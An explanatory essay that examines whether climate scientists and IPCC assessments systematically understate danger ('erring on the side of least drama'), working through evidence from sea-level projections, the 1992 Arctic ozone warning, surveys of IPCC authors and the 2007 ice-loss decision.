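# Do climate scientists understate danger? The "least drama" argument and what it implies for assessments of AI risk

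## What does the claim say, and what would count as evidence for it?

The least-drama claim holds that scientists systematically err toward less alarming conclusions. It arose in the study of climate science. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues called the tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They argued that climate scientists had more often understated than exaggerated the speed and extent of climate change, and they suspected that the scientific habit of restraint was a cause. If they are right, a government that prepares for what an expert report describes may prepare for too little.

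Two of the four authors, Keynyn Brysse and Naomi Oreskes, study science and its history. Jessica O'Reilly worked in a sociology department, and Michael Oppenheimer is a geoscientist at Princeton. They were responding to skeptics of human-caused climate change, who for two decades had accused climate scientists of alarmism. The skeptics said the scientists read too much into their evidence, often alleging that they wanted media attention and research money. Brysse and colleagues pointed out that this charge could now be checked, because scientists had made specific projections since the late 1980s and enough time had passed to compare some of them with what happened.

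The paper takes most of these comparisons from other researchers, who published them between 2007 and 2009, and also reviews some of the literature on hurricanes and permafrost. The results were mixed but leaned toward underestimation. Sea level, Arctic sea ice and rainfall in already wet regions had changed faster than projected. Temperature had run close to most projections, though below those made in 1990. Official statements about hurricanes differed little from a later expert review. The paper also includes two case studies, on Arctic ozone and the West Antarctic ice sheet, which draw on interviews with scientists conducted between 2008 and 2011.

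Brysse and colleagues think scientists fear predicting too much harm more than predicting too little, which gives them a reason to err toward understatement. They also suggest that this tendency may be stronger in groups writing a joint report than in individuals. The support for this second point is thin, since it rests mainly on the ice-sheet case, and they asked for more research on it.

### IPCC reports and their vocabulary

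Most of the evidence concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has published climate assessments since 1990. In an assessment, a group of experts judges what the published research shows, usually for governments. The IPCC has three Working Groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and the ways of limiting it (Chen, Rojas and colleagues, *Framing, Context and Methods*, 2021). The dispute over least drama is mainly about the first group's work. That group's 2021 report is around 3,000 pages long and cites more than 14,000 papers, according to Carbon Brief's *The IPCC's sixth assessment report on climate science*, and reviewers sent in more than 70,000 comments.

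Few people read 3,000 pages, so the IPCC publishes each report with two summaries. The chapters contain the full review of the research, and the Technical Summary condenses them for readers who want scientific detail. The Summary for Policymakers is much shorter. Governments approve it line by line, in consultation with the scientists who drafted it (IPCC, 2024). They accept the chapters and the Technical Summary as a whole, without going through the wording. The authors may then edit the chapters where consistency with the approved summary requires it, so a change in the summary's wording can lead to changes in the chapters.

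The 2021 report is still the IPCC's latest on the physical science. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed on a budget for 2027 in December 2026 but again put off settling the timetable for the next round of reports. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four timetables, all of which would deliver the next physical-science report in April or May 2028.

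A projection is an estimate of what will happen if emissions follow a given path, called an emissions scenario. *Climate Change 2021*, the Summary for Policymakers of the latest report (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021), used five scenarios. Its best estimate of warming by 2081–2100, relative to 1850–1900, is 1.4°C if carbon dioxide emissions fall to net zero around the middle of the century, 2.7°C if they stay near current levels until then, and 4.4°C if they roughly double by 2050. The summary does not assess how likely any of these scenarios is, so it would be a mistake to read 4.4°C as a forecast, or to call it a false alarm because emissions turned out lower.

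How much the climate warms along a given path depends largely on climate sensitivity. Somerville (2025), in *The Sixth Assessment Report of the IPCC*, defines this as the warming expected from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere once the climate reaches equilibrium, which takes time because the oceans warm slowly. Allan and colleagues give a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C. The width of the range matters as much as its middle, because if the true value were 5°C, the same doubling would eventually bring two-thirds more warming than the best estimate.

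Words such as "likely" have fixed meanings in these reports. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" as at least 90%, and "virtually certain" as at least 99%. "Unlikely" means at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. "About as likely as not" covers probabilities between 33% and 66%.

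A "likely" range leaves up to a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside it. IPCC authors also rate their confidence in many findings, from very low to very high. This rating reflects how good the evidence is and how much experts agree, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading it as a probability.

### Four claims under one name

People who say that climate scientists understate danger may mean any of four things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

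The claim may mean that scientists say less in public than they believe, which the climate modeler James Hansen calls "scientific reticence". Evidence for this would be a gap between what scientists think privately and what they publish. Brysse and colleagues have some testimony of this sort. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them in 2009 that for many climate scenarios scientists' best guesses were worse than the published figures. That is one man's impression of his colleagues' views, and a confidential survey of report authors would be much stronger evidence. Even a proven gap would not show which figure was right. If the private estimates were too pessimistic, reticence would have made the reports more accurate.

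A different claim is that assessments set their central estimates, the values they treat as most likely, too low. We can test this by comparing the estimates with what later happened, without knowing what scientists privately believed. Scientists can be candid and still estimate too low because their models leave something out. For example, Brysse and colleagues note that IPCC projections had not accounted for the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release. That omission lowers estimates of warming whether or not anyone was trying to avoid drama.

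The claim about tails concerns unlikely but extreme values, which an assessment can leave out even if its central estimate is right. *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, a Scientific American article by some of the same researchers, describes how this might happen. Suppose most experts put a quantity between 1 and 10, while a few think it could reach 100. All of them can agree on 1 to 10, so the group reports that range. Later observations will seldom reveal the omission. If the omitted outcome had a 5% chance of occurring, then 19 times out of 20 it will not occur, and the report will look fine. Comparing the assessment with the spread of expert opinion at the time it was written gives better evidence.

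In guidance for IPCC authors, Mastrandrea and colleagues encouraged them to report on the tails, with numbers where possible, and warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. In the 2021 summary, Allan and colleagues give a likely sea level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 meters by 2100 under very high emissions, and add that they cannot rule out a rise approaching 2 meters. They label that figure "low confidence" and keep it outside the likely range, so a reader who takes away only the range will miss it. One could argue that this plays down the extreme case, but the summary does include it.

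Finally, some people mean that the summaries are milder than the chapters they summarize. De Pryck and Hulme's *Governmental Approval* (2022) describes member states as active participants in the assessment because they approve the summary line by line. If the softening happens at that stage, government delegates may be responsible for it, and scientists' habits would explain little of it. One safeguard is that the report's authors decide whether an amendment is scientifically correct, according to *IPCC AR6 made easy*, a guide from the German climate service GERICS. The IPCC says the process makes the summary clearer and more direct. One could check by comparing the approved text with the chapters, and preferably with earlier drafts too, since the authors may have adjusted the chapters afterward.

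Brysse and colleagues offer evidence on reticence, central estimates and tails, and treat all of it as one tendency. They do not compare any report's summary with its chapters. These distinctions matter because evidence of one kind of understatement is not evidence of another. Sea level rising faster than projected does not show that anyone held back a private view, and a delegate who softens a sentence in the summary does not lower the estimate in the chapter.

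### What a fair test requires

Bias would show up as a pattern of misses in one direction that chance would seldom produce. A single projection that proved too low is not evidence of bias, because unbiased forecasters also miss, and about half of their misses are too low. Suppose someone checks ten projections, each as likely to prove too low as too high. Eight or more would prove too low by chance in about one of every eighteen such checks, so even eight out of ten would be suggestive at best.

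That calculation also assumes ten independent projections, and climate variables are not independent. Water expands as it warms, so anyone who underestimates ocean warming will tend to underestimate sea level rise too. Brysse and colleagues list both variables. They also note that two of the reviews they rely on used much of the same data. They are reassured that different scientists reached the same judgment, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the reviews had used separate data.

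A fair test must also use the emissions that occurred. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), treat a projection as a prediction conditional on its scenario, since climate modelers cannot be expected to foresee economic growth or new technology. Of the 17 temperature projections they examined, 10 were consistent with observations before any adjustment, and 14 were consistent after adjusting for differences in radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. By this standard, one item in the 2013 review by Brysse and colleagues should probably be dropped. They noted that carbon dioxide emissions had tracked the high-end scenarios and counted this, with a caveat, as fitting the pattern of underestimation. But emissions depend on what people burn, so they don't show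 whether scientists misjudged how the climate responds.

The choice of cases also matters, because anyone who looks for understated dangers will find some, as will anyone who looks for exaggerated ones. Hausfather and colleagues chose theirs by a rule that did not depend on the result. They searched for papers from before the early 1990s that gave both a path of future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels behind it, which yielded 14 projections, and added those of the first three IPCC reports. Brysse and colleagues used existing comparisons on subjects prominent in public debate, without a comparable rule for selecting them, and acknowledged that these covered a small part of all climate projections. Researchers probably have more reason to write up a surprising miss than a projection that came true. If so, a review of published comparisons will make the record look worse than it is.

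Natural variability can make a sound projection look wrong for a decade or more. Allan and colleagues estimate that it can shift global temperature in any single year by about 0.25°C in either direction. They also find that natural fluctuations partly masked human-caused warming between 1998 and 2012. A test confined to those years would have made good projections look alarmist. Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of their main analysis because they had only ten years of observations to compare it with.

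It is too early to score some projections. In 2013 the IPCC gave a likely range of 0.3°C to 0.7°C for the warming between 1986–2005 and 2016–2035. A decade later, climatelabbook's *Comparing climate predictions with subsequent observations* updated the comparison between projections and observations, but the second period still has years left. This projection can eventually be scored because it names a quantity, a period and a probability.

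If a body of projections passed every one of these tests and still came out too low, that would show a tendency to underestimate but would not explain it. Brysse and colleagues offered aversion to drama as a hypothesis that they found plausible and consistent with what they knew of scientific culture. They expected several factors to be at work in any given case. They noted, for example, that the climate may respond nonlinearly, so that projections keep lagging behind as people continue to disturb it, whatever the culture of science. They also thought that political attacks had made some scientists more cautious, but they doubted that pressure centered on the United States could explain a pattern in international reports. The later Scientific American article likewise does not attribute every underestimate to the pressures it describes, and it says that one has to look closely at a particular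 case to know whether those pressures were operating.

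## Why would careful scientists understate a danger?

### Hansen's account of reticence

James Hansen offered an explanation six years before Brysse and colleagues did. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), he argued, mainly from his own experience, that scientists were too reluctant to tell the public how far the sea might rise.

One of Hansen's experiences came from a lawsuit that car manufacturers had brought against California's air regulator. He said sea level was likely to rise more than a meter this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing. The manufacturers' lawyer got him to concede that he was not a glaciologist, then challenged him to name one who publicly agreed with him. He could not think of one on the spot. This dismayed him, because the scientists he talked and emailed with seemed deeply worried about the ice sheets. But some of them may have kept quiet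 because, despite their worry, they did not think a rise of more than a meter was likely.

Hansen suspected a "John Mercer effect", named after a glaciologist at Ohio State University. Mercer (1978), in *West Antarctic ice sheet and CO2 greenhouse effect*, warned that warming from fossil fuels could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several meters. Hansen recalled that people treated the scientists who called this alarmist as more authoritative, although it was not obvious who was right. Mercer's colleague Lonnie Thompson gave a similar account in the Toledo Blade's *Eccentric OSU scientist vindicated on melting, global warming predictions* (2014), adding that Mercer struggled to get funding after the paper. By then the New York Times had reported the collapse of part of the ice sheet and judged that events were unfolding much as Mercer predicted. Appell (2014) quotes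 the story in *1978 Antarctic Prediction Fulfilled*.

This testimony comes from two sympathetic people, decades later. Neither compared Mercer's grants with his critics', or with his own before 1978. Mercer's colleagues also had some reason to be wary, because they had heard about collapsing ice before. A history of ice-sheet science from the American Institute of Physics describes earlier speculation that Antarctic ice might spread across the southern oceans and bring on an ice age, perhaps within decades. Few scientists believed it, since most of the ice seemed firmly grounded. Mercer had a better argument, because much of the West Antarctic sheet rests on rock below sea level.

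Hansen's own loss of funding is a more specific case. After he and his colleagues published a 1981 paper on the likely climate effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund their research and criticized parts of the paper at a workshop and in print. The criticism links the decision to the paper, but officials may have found the paper too frightening or simply thought it was wrong. Hansen had the impression that scientists who preached caution were more successful at getting money, but he conceded that these matters were subjective and that he could not see how to prove them.

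He also proposed, based on research into how people discount delayed rewards, that scientists worry more about "crying wolf" than about "fiddling while Rome burns" because the first danger is more immediate. A false prediction of disaster next spring may embarrass a scientist within months, but an underestimate of ice sheet loss may go unnoticed until after the scientist retires. This could explain why scientists' errors tend to be underestimates. Brysse and colleagues point out that a general wish to avoid mistakes could not explain this, since an underestimate is also a mistake. If his explanation is right, we should expect scientists to understate slow dangers more than those that become apparent within a year or two.

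### Scientific norms and the dinosaurs

Brysse and colleagues put more weight on the values that scientists learn from one another. They start from the sociologist Robert Merton's four norms of science, which include organized skepticism, the expectation that scientists will question every claim. They also add qualities that scientists expect of each other as individuals, such as dispassion and restraint.

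According to the "least drama" argument, anyone with a new claim bears the burden of proof, and a dramatic claim meets extra distrust because it stirs emotion, which scientists regard as a threat to good judgment. They may also distrust the person making it. A scientist's career depends on the trust of peers, so it is safer to hold back a dramatic result until the evidence is unusually strong. If estimates of half a meter and two meters of sea level rise have equally good support, scientists publish the lower one and do more work on the higher one. Published estimates end up too low, although nobody has lied and nobody outside science has interfered.

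Skepticism about surprising results would not by itself lead scientists to understate danger, because it would apply equally to surprisingly low and surprisingly high estimates. The argument therefore depends on the step about emotion, which has the least evidence behind it. Brysse and colleagues support that step with writings on the culture of science, not with a comparison of how scientists treat alarming and reassuring results of equal quality. They also suggest that women may face greater penalties than men for sounding alarmed, but they leave this question to future research.

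They do offer a test of sorts from outside politics. In the 1980s and 1990s, geologists and paleontologists argued over whether a giant meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs. No industry had a stake in the answer, yet many of them resisted the idea. Stephen Jay Gould, who accepted it early, complained that his colleagues treated gradual change as part of the definition of science. Dale Russell, another paleontologist, thought that his colleagues would favor whichever explanation fit the data with "minimum astonishment". Anthony Hallam, an opponent of the impact hypothesis, wrote that it was more satisfying to look for causes among familiar phenomena than in outer space. (The passage comes from a paper on an earlier extinction, at the end of the Triassic period.)

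The dinosaur case makes it plausible that scientists can resist a dramatic idea without any political pressure, but it does not transfer easily to climate projections. These scientists were bothered by how strange the idea was. An impact 66 million years ago is no danger to anyone alive, so the case is weak evidence of how scientists treat warnings. Since the nineteenth century, geologists had also associated sudden catastrophes with religious accounts of Earth's history, which gave them their own reason to resist the idea. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that physicists and chemists do not share this background, and many climate scientists come from those fields. The impact hypothesis also won acceptance. If Brysse and colleagues had picked a dramatic idea that failed, such as the Antarctic ice age, the same skepticism would look sensible.

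### Pressure from outside science

Climate scientists, unlike the dinosaur researchers, have organized opponents. *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge* (Freudenburg and Muselli, 2010) argues that one-sided criticism can bias a scientific consensus even if every scientist is honest. If critics attack only the alarming findings, scientists will correct the errors in those findings, while errors in reassuring ones remain. Freudenburg and Muselli compare science to walking a tightrope, where concentrating on not falling to the left makes a fall to the right more likely. As a precedent, they cite Paul Hirt's study of logging on US public lands, which found that timber interests, often allied with the Forest Service, supported research that made high levels of logging look sustainable and hired skilled experts to attack research that did not.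 The scientists may not have realized that their estimates were drifting.

To test the idea, Freudenburg and Muselli collected reports of new scientific findings from four newspapers. Earlier research had found that these newspapers exaggerated the amount of dispute about climate science, so they seemed unlikely to favor bad news. The new findings were more than twenty times as likely to suggest that climate change was worse than expected as that it was milder. This held in the period covered by the earlier research and in 2008.

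The ratio is striking, but it is based only on findings that newspapers chose to print. A newspaper can overstate disagreement among scientists and still prefer a story about faster melting to one about slower melting. A sample drawn from scientific journals would avoid this problem, but it would not show that attacks had caused the earlier estimates to be too low.

Industry attacks on scientists may be one cause. Benjamin Santer was the lead author of the chapter of the IPCC's 1995 report that attributed global warming to human activity. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to that report and the next, told Brysse and colleagues that industry had "absolutely vilified" Santer, and that this made other authors much more cautious in later assessments. This is one scientist's view of his colleagues, but he was close to the process.

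Brysse and colleagues doubt that outside pressure alone explains the understatement. They argue that scientists have often stood up to outsiders, and that an attack may make some more defiant. They think pressure matters because it pushes in the same direction as scientific norms. This seems psychologically plausible to us. A researcher who would refuse to drop a finding to please an oil company may willingly add another caveat, since good scientists are supposed to add caveats.

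Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues (2015), in *Seepage*, go further and argue that contrarian claims have crept into scientists' own thinking. They propose three psychological mechanisms:

- **Stereotype threat:** scientists who know that others see them as alarmists play down their findings to avoid fitting the label.
- **Pluralistic ignorance:** a loud minority leads people to misjudge what most of their colleagues believe.
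- **The third-person effect:** people assume that propaganda works on others but not on themselves, and so fail to guard against it.

Their example is the supposed "pause" in global warming in the years after 1998. According to Inside Climate News' *Climate Denial Takes a Toll on Scientists—and Science*, they examined more than 40 studies of the slowdown. They contend that scientists let their opponents frame the subject. Climate scientists disagreed about this. In Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*, Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University said the results struck a chord with him. Richard Betts of the UK Met Office wrote a long critique, which the same post answers.

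Climate scientists might have written many of the same papers even if no contrarian had mentioned a pause, because explaining natural fluctuations is part of their job. Oreskes also co-wrote the 2013 least-drama paper, so the two papers are not independent judgments.

### The Arctic ozone warning of 1992

Brysse and colleagues use an episode from ozone research to show what can happen to scientists who raise a false alarm. By 1992, scientists understood how chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a group of industrial chemicals, opened a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is held in compounds that don't react with ozone. In a very cold polar winter, clouds form, and reactions on the cloud particles release the chlorine. The clouds also freeze out the nitrogen compounds that would otherwise bind the chlorine again. When sunlight returns,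 chlorine atoms react with ozone to form chlorine monoxide, and further reactions free the atoms to destroy more ozone. Severe ozone loss therefore requires cold that lasts until sunlight returns.

In January 1992, an expedition organized by NASA measured record levels of chlorine monoxide in the Arctic. The American Institute of Physics' *Arctic Measurements Indicate the Chilly Prospect of Ozone Depletion* (1992) reports a peak of 1,500 parts per trillion, compared with about 20 in a normal mid-latitude summer. Over large areas, levels were at times high enough to destroy at least 1% of the ozone per day.

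The expedition's leaders debated whether to wait two months, until the end of the mission, before saying anything. A NASA history of the ozone program (2023) recounts that some researchers urged caution. After an earlier expedition, the participants had agreed to keep anything they were still arguing about out of press releases and congressional testimony, but this time they did not apply that rule. On February 3, the project manager Michael Kurylo and the chief scientist James Anderson told a news conference that an ozone hole over the Northern Hemisphere was increasingly likely and that 30% of the ozone could be gone by March. Kurylo said that everyone should be alarmed, and Anderson called for faster controls on the chemicals. JPL's *UARS shows high ozone depletion over populated area*, a release from a NASA laboratory, was more guarded, stating that whether a hole formed would depend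 on how long the high levels lasted.

The warning had immediate effects. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover. Senator Al Gore spoke of an ozone hole above Kennebunkport, where President George H. W. Bush had his summer home, though NASA had never forecast one there. The Senate voted 96–0 to phase out the chemicals faster, and on February 11 Bush moved the deadline for ending US production from 2000 to the end of 1995.

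But the cold had already broken in mid-January, about three weeks before the news conference. Temperatures were low enough for the clouds to form, on and off, over a span of only 39 days, compared with 68 in an average winter. Chlorine monoxide fell by more than half between January and February. The expedition still found an ozone loss of about 20% at altitudes of 16 to 17 kilometers, according to the American Institute of Physics, but no hole formed, and the team announced this on April 30.

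The *Washington Times* ran a column headed "NASA Cries Wolf on Ozone", and the *Wall Street Journal* called the reversal a blow to the agency's credibility. Some scientists also criticized NASA. David Hofmann of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) complained that NASA should have told the public that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo might have made the year unusual. But the expedition found no evidence that the volcano had much effect on Arctic chemistry.

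Brysse and colleagues believe the experience made NASA more cautious. They quote a spokesman who said that the agency would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". But according to NASA's history, he was explaining why there would be no interim report on newer findings, which some members of the team wanted. Since the newer measurements were reassuring, his caution left the alarm uncorrected for longer. The agency's scientists also continued to make alarming predictions. In 1998, a team from NASA and Columbia University predicted that greenhouse gases would bring springtime ozone holes to the Arctic within a few decades. In 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, Arctic ozone did fall to the lowest level on record, and NASA compared the loss to that in some Antarctic years.

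So the episode is good evidence that a false alarm can bring public ridicule, but not that ridicule leads scientists to understate danger. The scientists in this case had frightening but incomplete data, and they chose to speak.

### What scientists believe in private

Hansen gives an example of reticence from 1989, after he had told Congress that human-made greenhouse gases were already warming the world. Scientists at a conference told a reporter that if they voted in secret, most of them would say the warming was probably there. They were bothered that Hansen was telling Congress things they were reluctant to say themselves.

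The scientists' private and public views did differ, and Hansen turned out to be right. Ball (2007) nevertheless defends Hansen's colleagues in *When it's right to be reticent*. He argues that the evidence in 1989 could not yet rule out natural variability, and that Hansen could just as easily have been wrong. In Ball's view, the scientists had a hunch and declined to present it as a finding.

The interviews by Brysse and colleagues are consistent with Hansen's story. Shanklin attributed the gap he saw between best guesses and published figures to a "crying wolf principle" that if you warn too often, nobody believes you when the danger is real. Harris said that every IPCC report had underemphasized the more extreme possibilities.

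For *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (2024), Wynes, Davis and colleagues sent a survey in late 2022 to 909 authors from the latest round of IPCC reports, and 211 (23%) completed it. Each respondent estimated four future outcomes and guessed the other authors' average answer.

| Outcome | Median own estimate | Median guess about peers |
|---|---|---|
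| Maximum warming by 2100 | 2.7°C | 2.7°C |
| Chance of reaching 3°C by 2100 | 50% | 50% |
| Year of net zero carbon dioxide emissions | 2075 | 2070 |
| Carbon dioxide removal in 2050 (billion tons a year) | 5 | 6 |

If scientists were hiding their fears from each other, each would tend to think the others were more optimistic. Wynes and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind on the two temperature questions. They found a small one on the other two questions, which they say could count as weak evidence for the least-drama claim. Authors with unusually high or low estimates tended to think their own views were close to average. That does not fit well with pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly believe that most of their colleagues disagree with them.

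The survey is a limited test of reticence. Weighting the answers by gender, continent and Working Group made little difference, but more worried authors may have been keener to reply, and the weighting cannot correct for that. A larger problem is that the answers depend heavily on what respondents expect governments to do. The IPCC does not say how likely its emissions scenarios are, so there is no official figure to compare with the authors' 2.7°C.

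One result may reflect private pessimism about the climate itself. The median date for net zero, 2075, fits scenarios that keep warming below 2°C, yet the same group expected 2.7°C. Wynes and colleagues suggest that some authors may think the climate will respond more strongly than the models indicate. They also suggest that the authors may have expected weak action on other greenhouse gases, or may not have known which dates go with which temperatures. To find out, researchers would have to ask authors how much warming or sea level rise they expect under a stated scenario, and compare their answers with the report.

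### Incentives to exaggerate

Scientists also have reasons to overstate a danger. Frightening results attract attention, journals favor striking findings, and agencies need funding. Melvyn Shapiro, a NOAA meteorologist, said of the 1992 ozone warning, "This is about money." *Reason*'s hostile account of the episode, *The Hole Story* (1992), pointed out that funding for NASA's climate program was due to double by fiscal year 1993.

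Reason also reported a case that suggests pressure in the opposite direction from Mercer's. Walter Komhyr, another NOAA meteorologist, published data linking ozone loss to sea-surface temperatures, which would have made CFCs less important. He said that several atmospheric chemists then berated him because they feared for the funding of their CFC projects. Satellite data later confirmed that the chemists were right about the main cause of the Antarctic hole, which was industrial chlorine. Komhyr's story is still about as strong as evidence of pressure toward alarm as Mercer's is of pressure toward caution.

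The pressures to exaggerate and to understate could both be real, because they may act on different people. An agency asking Congress for a new program benefits if the problem looks serious, while a panel choosing among individual researchers may prefer the one who sounds careful. Hansen similarly says that drawing attention to global warming may have helped the field as a whole get money, but did not help individuals like Mercer who took the risk of speaking out. If this is right, we would expect press releases to be more dramatic than assessments of the same findings.

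Other studies could help separate these explanations. One could track researchers with similar records and compare the grants they won after publishing either unusually alarming or unusually reassuring results. Another could send reviewers two versions of the same paper that differ only in whether the result is alarming or reassuring. Reviewers should demand more evidence for the alarming version if scientific norms discourage drama, and less if a taste for striking results dominates. The two results would have to be equally surprising, since otherwise a dislike of drama would look the same as a dislike of novelty. If outside pressure explains the caution, it should be greatest where attacks have been heaviest, for instance among American scientists after the campaign against Santer.

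## What do consensus procedures do to extreme possibilities?

An assessment can leave out an extreme possibility even if every scientist who works on it is candid. Its authors have to turn many opinions into one text by a deadline, and then get governments to agree to the summary. If they include only what they all accept, they will leave out the views of both the most and the least worried experts.

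### How the IPCC produces a finding

According to the guide *IPCC Process*, governments and observer organizations nominate experts to write each report. *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) explains that contributing authors supply text, data and graphs, which lead authors combine into a chapter. The published research they draw on has to meet a cut-off date. A paper with a frightening result that came out too late for the 2007 report had to wait for the next one, in 2013. The deadline also keeps out late papers with reassuring results, so it makes reports too mild only when newer results are more alarming than earlier ones.

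The lead authors then decide how to turn the research into a number. Michael Oppenheimer, a lead author of several IPCC reports, told Peck (2007) in an interview for *IEEE Spectrum* that for the physical climate they typically take the full spread of results from the available models. He warned that some models are "cousins" with the same bias. If every model lacks some process, the range will leave out its possible effects. Extreme possibilities are probably easiest to lose at this step.

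Experts then review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. The 1999 version of the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* normally allowed eight weeks for the expert round and never less than six. Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who do not write any of it. Under the IPCC (2024) rules on author roles, they must ensure that the text adequately reflects genuine controversies. A reviewer who thinks a chapter overlooks a danger can therefore object, but the lead authors still write the chapter. The IPCC later publishes the review comments and the authors' responses.

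Caveats are harder to keep in the Summary for Policymakers because it is so short. Chapter authors can use a page to explain why a range may be too low, while the summary has room for a table and a few sentences. Governments then review it line by line. For *Inside the IPCC*, O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck (2024) conducted more than 200 interviews during the latest round of reports and watched the approval sessions over Zoom. They found that delegates edit the text to reach consensus, "sometimes at the expense of clarity", though they think the process gives the text authority that helps international climate politics proceed.

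Approval by consensus can remove a disputed extreme, but it does not automatically favor mild wording. Delegates from oil-exporting countries and low-lying ones would presumably push in opposite directions. In the dispute over the timetable for the next reports, some governments are asking for more time to review them before approval, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

If authors edit a chapter to match the approved summary, the IPCC identifies the change in writing, according to one of its fact sheets. Outsiders can therefore check whether a late edit removed a warning.

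### The 2007 decision on ice loss

The best-documented case of a missing extreme concerns dynamic ice loss, which occurs when glaciers flow faster into the sea. In their 2001 report, IPCC authors judged that the West Antarctic ice sheet would be stable through 2100. They also gave a highly uncertain upper limit on how fast it might disintegrate after that.

Then parts of Antarctica began to change faster than the models predicted. In early 2002 a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf, a floating platform of ice beside the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up in less than five weeks. The glaciers behind it sped up, apparently because the shelf no longer held them back. The ice-sheet models captured neither change. Some experts thought such changes were temporary noise, but many who studied West Antarctica revised their views.

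Brysse and colleagues list four ways in which the authors of the 2007 report could have handled this:

1. Use the existing ice-sheet models and warn readers about their newly discovered flaws.
2. Estimate the ice loss by several simpler methods, and print all the results with a discussion of how credible each was.
3. Leave out any change in ice flow, and label the resulting sea level range a probable lower bound.
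4. Calculate the better-understood contributions, add a small amount for ice flow continuing at about its recent rate, and make no forecast of how the flow might change.

The authors chose to assume a constant flow. They had considered the simpler methods, but research using them was new and had not yet gone through peer review. They had also considered calling their range a lower bound.

People usually quote IPCC (2007) as projecting 0.18 to 0.59 meters of sea level rise by 2100. That range runs from the bottom of the range for the lowest emissions scenario (0.18 to 0.38 meters) to the top of the range for the highest (0.26 to 0.59 meters). The table in the approved summary labels these figures "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". In the underlying chapter, IPCC (2007) explained that each scenario's range covered the middle 90% of model results, and that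 it could not assess how likely the range was to contain the true value, although it had done so for temperature.

The allowance for the ice sheets was small. *Draft Summary for Policymakers* (Alley, Berntsen and colleagues, 2006), the draft that went to governments, estimated that shrinkage of Greenland and Antarctica together raised the sea by 0.41 millimeters a year between 1993 and 2003, out of a total of about 3.1. At that pace the ice sheets would add about 4 centimeters in a century.

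Below the table, the Summary for Policymakers did discuss faster ice flow. If this contribution grew in proportion to global temperature, the tops of the ranges would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 meters, bringing the highest to as much as 0.79 meters. The summary said that larger values could not be excluded, but that the process was too poorly understood to give a likelihood, a best estimate or an upper bound. It also said there was "no consensus" on how much the processes missing from the models might matter. A careful reader could therefore learn that 0.59 meters was not a ceiling.

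The omission was probably the scientists' choice rather than the governments'. The executive summary of their chapter in IPCC (2007) treats faster ice flow in the same way, as a possible addition of 0.1 to 0.2 meters to the upper bound.

*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) criticized that choice in *Science* a few months later. It argued that the drive for consensus draws attention to expected outcomes, and that policymakers then fix on the published numbers. The passages that Grist reprinted point out that the new range was narrower than the one in the 2001 report and had a lower upper limit, although scientists had just learned that ice could move faster than they thought. The 2001 summary had given a figure for West Antarctica's possible long-term contribution, while the 2007 summary did not mention West Antarctica.

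They saw the same problem in the temperature ranges, which relied on carbon models that left out thawing permafrost and several other poorly understood processes. For the ice sheets, they said, the assessment could have used observed trends or probabilities obtained directly from experts.

The comparison with 2001 is less damning than it sounds. The approved summary attributes the narrower range mainly to better information about some contributions to sea level. A footnote adds that the 2001 report would have given similar ranges if it had treated uncertainty in the same way.

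Susan Solomon, one of the summary's drafting authors, and several colleagues answered in a letter to *Science*, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They called several of the critics' statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led them to understate the risk, and pointed to the summary's written warnings. In *Response*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) replied that "numbers are powerful" and that readers often ignore the qualifications around them. People were already citing 59 centimeters as the maximum without any caveat. Oppenheimer gave Peck the example of Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish writer who was then touring the United States, using the published range to argue that sea level rise was no big deal.

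Solomon and two other authors, Richard Alley and Jonathan Gregory, later defended the decision in interviews as the best judgment possible with the information they had. Brysse and colleagues concede that this may be true but find it equally plausible that the authors were too cautious.

The authors' defense is strongest on the science. They had a few years of surprising observations, models that could not reproduce them, and alternative methods that nobody had reviewed. They also had a reason not to call the range a lower bound, since they thought the ice flow might slow down as well as speed up. Their defense is weaker on presentation, because they had already calculated the extra 0.1 to 0.2 meters and could have put it in the table beside the other figures. Sea-level rise since then does not settle whether they presented the range well, because a range can turn out to be right and still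 give readers a poor idea of what its authors did not know.

### Why groups seek a single voice

O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, used interviews and IPCC documents to reconstruct how the West Antarctic estimate disappeared between 2001 and 2007. They attributed the disappearance to several changes that happened at once: new data, new writing teams, a new chapter structure and more public attention to the IPCC. The IPCC report's writers agreed that the new data were the main reason, but O'Reilly and her colleagues argued that how the IPCC had organized people and chapters made the uncertainty harder to handle.

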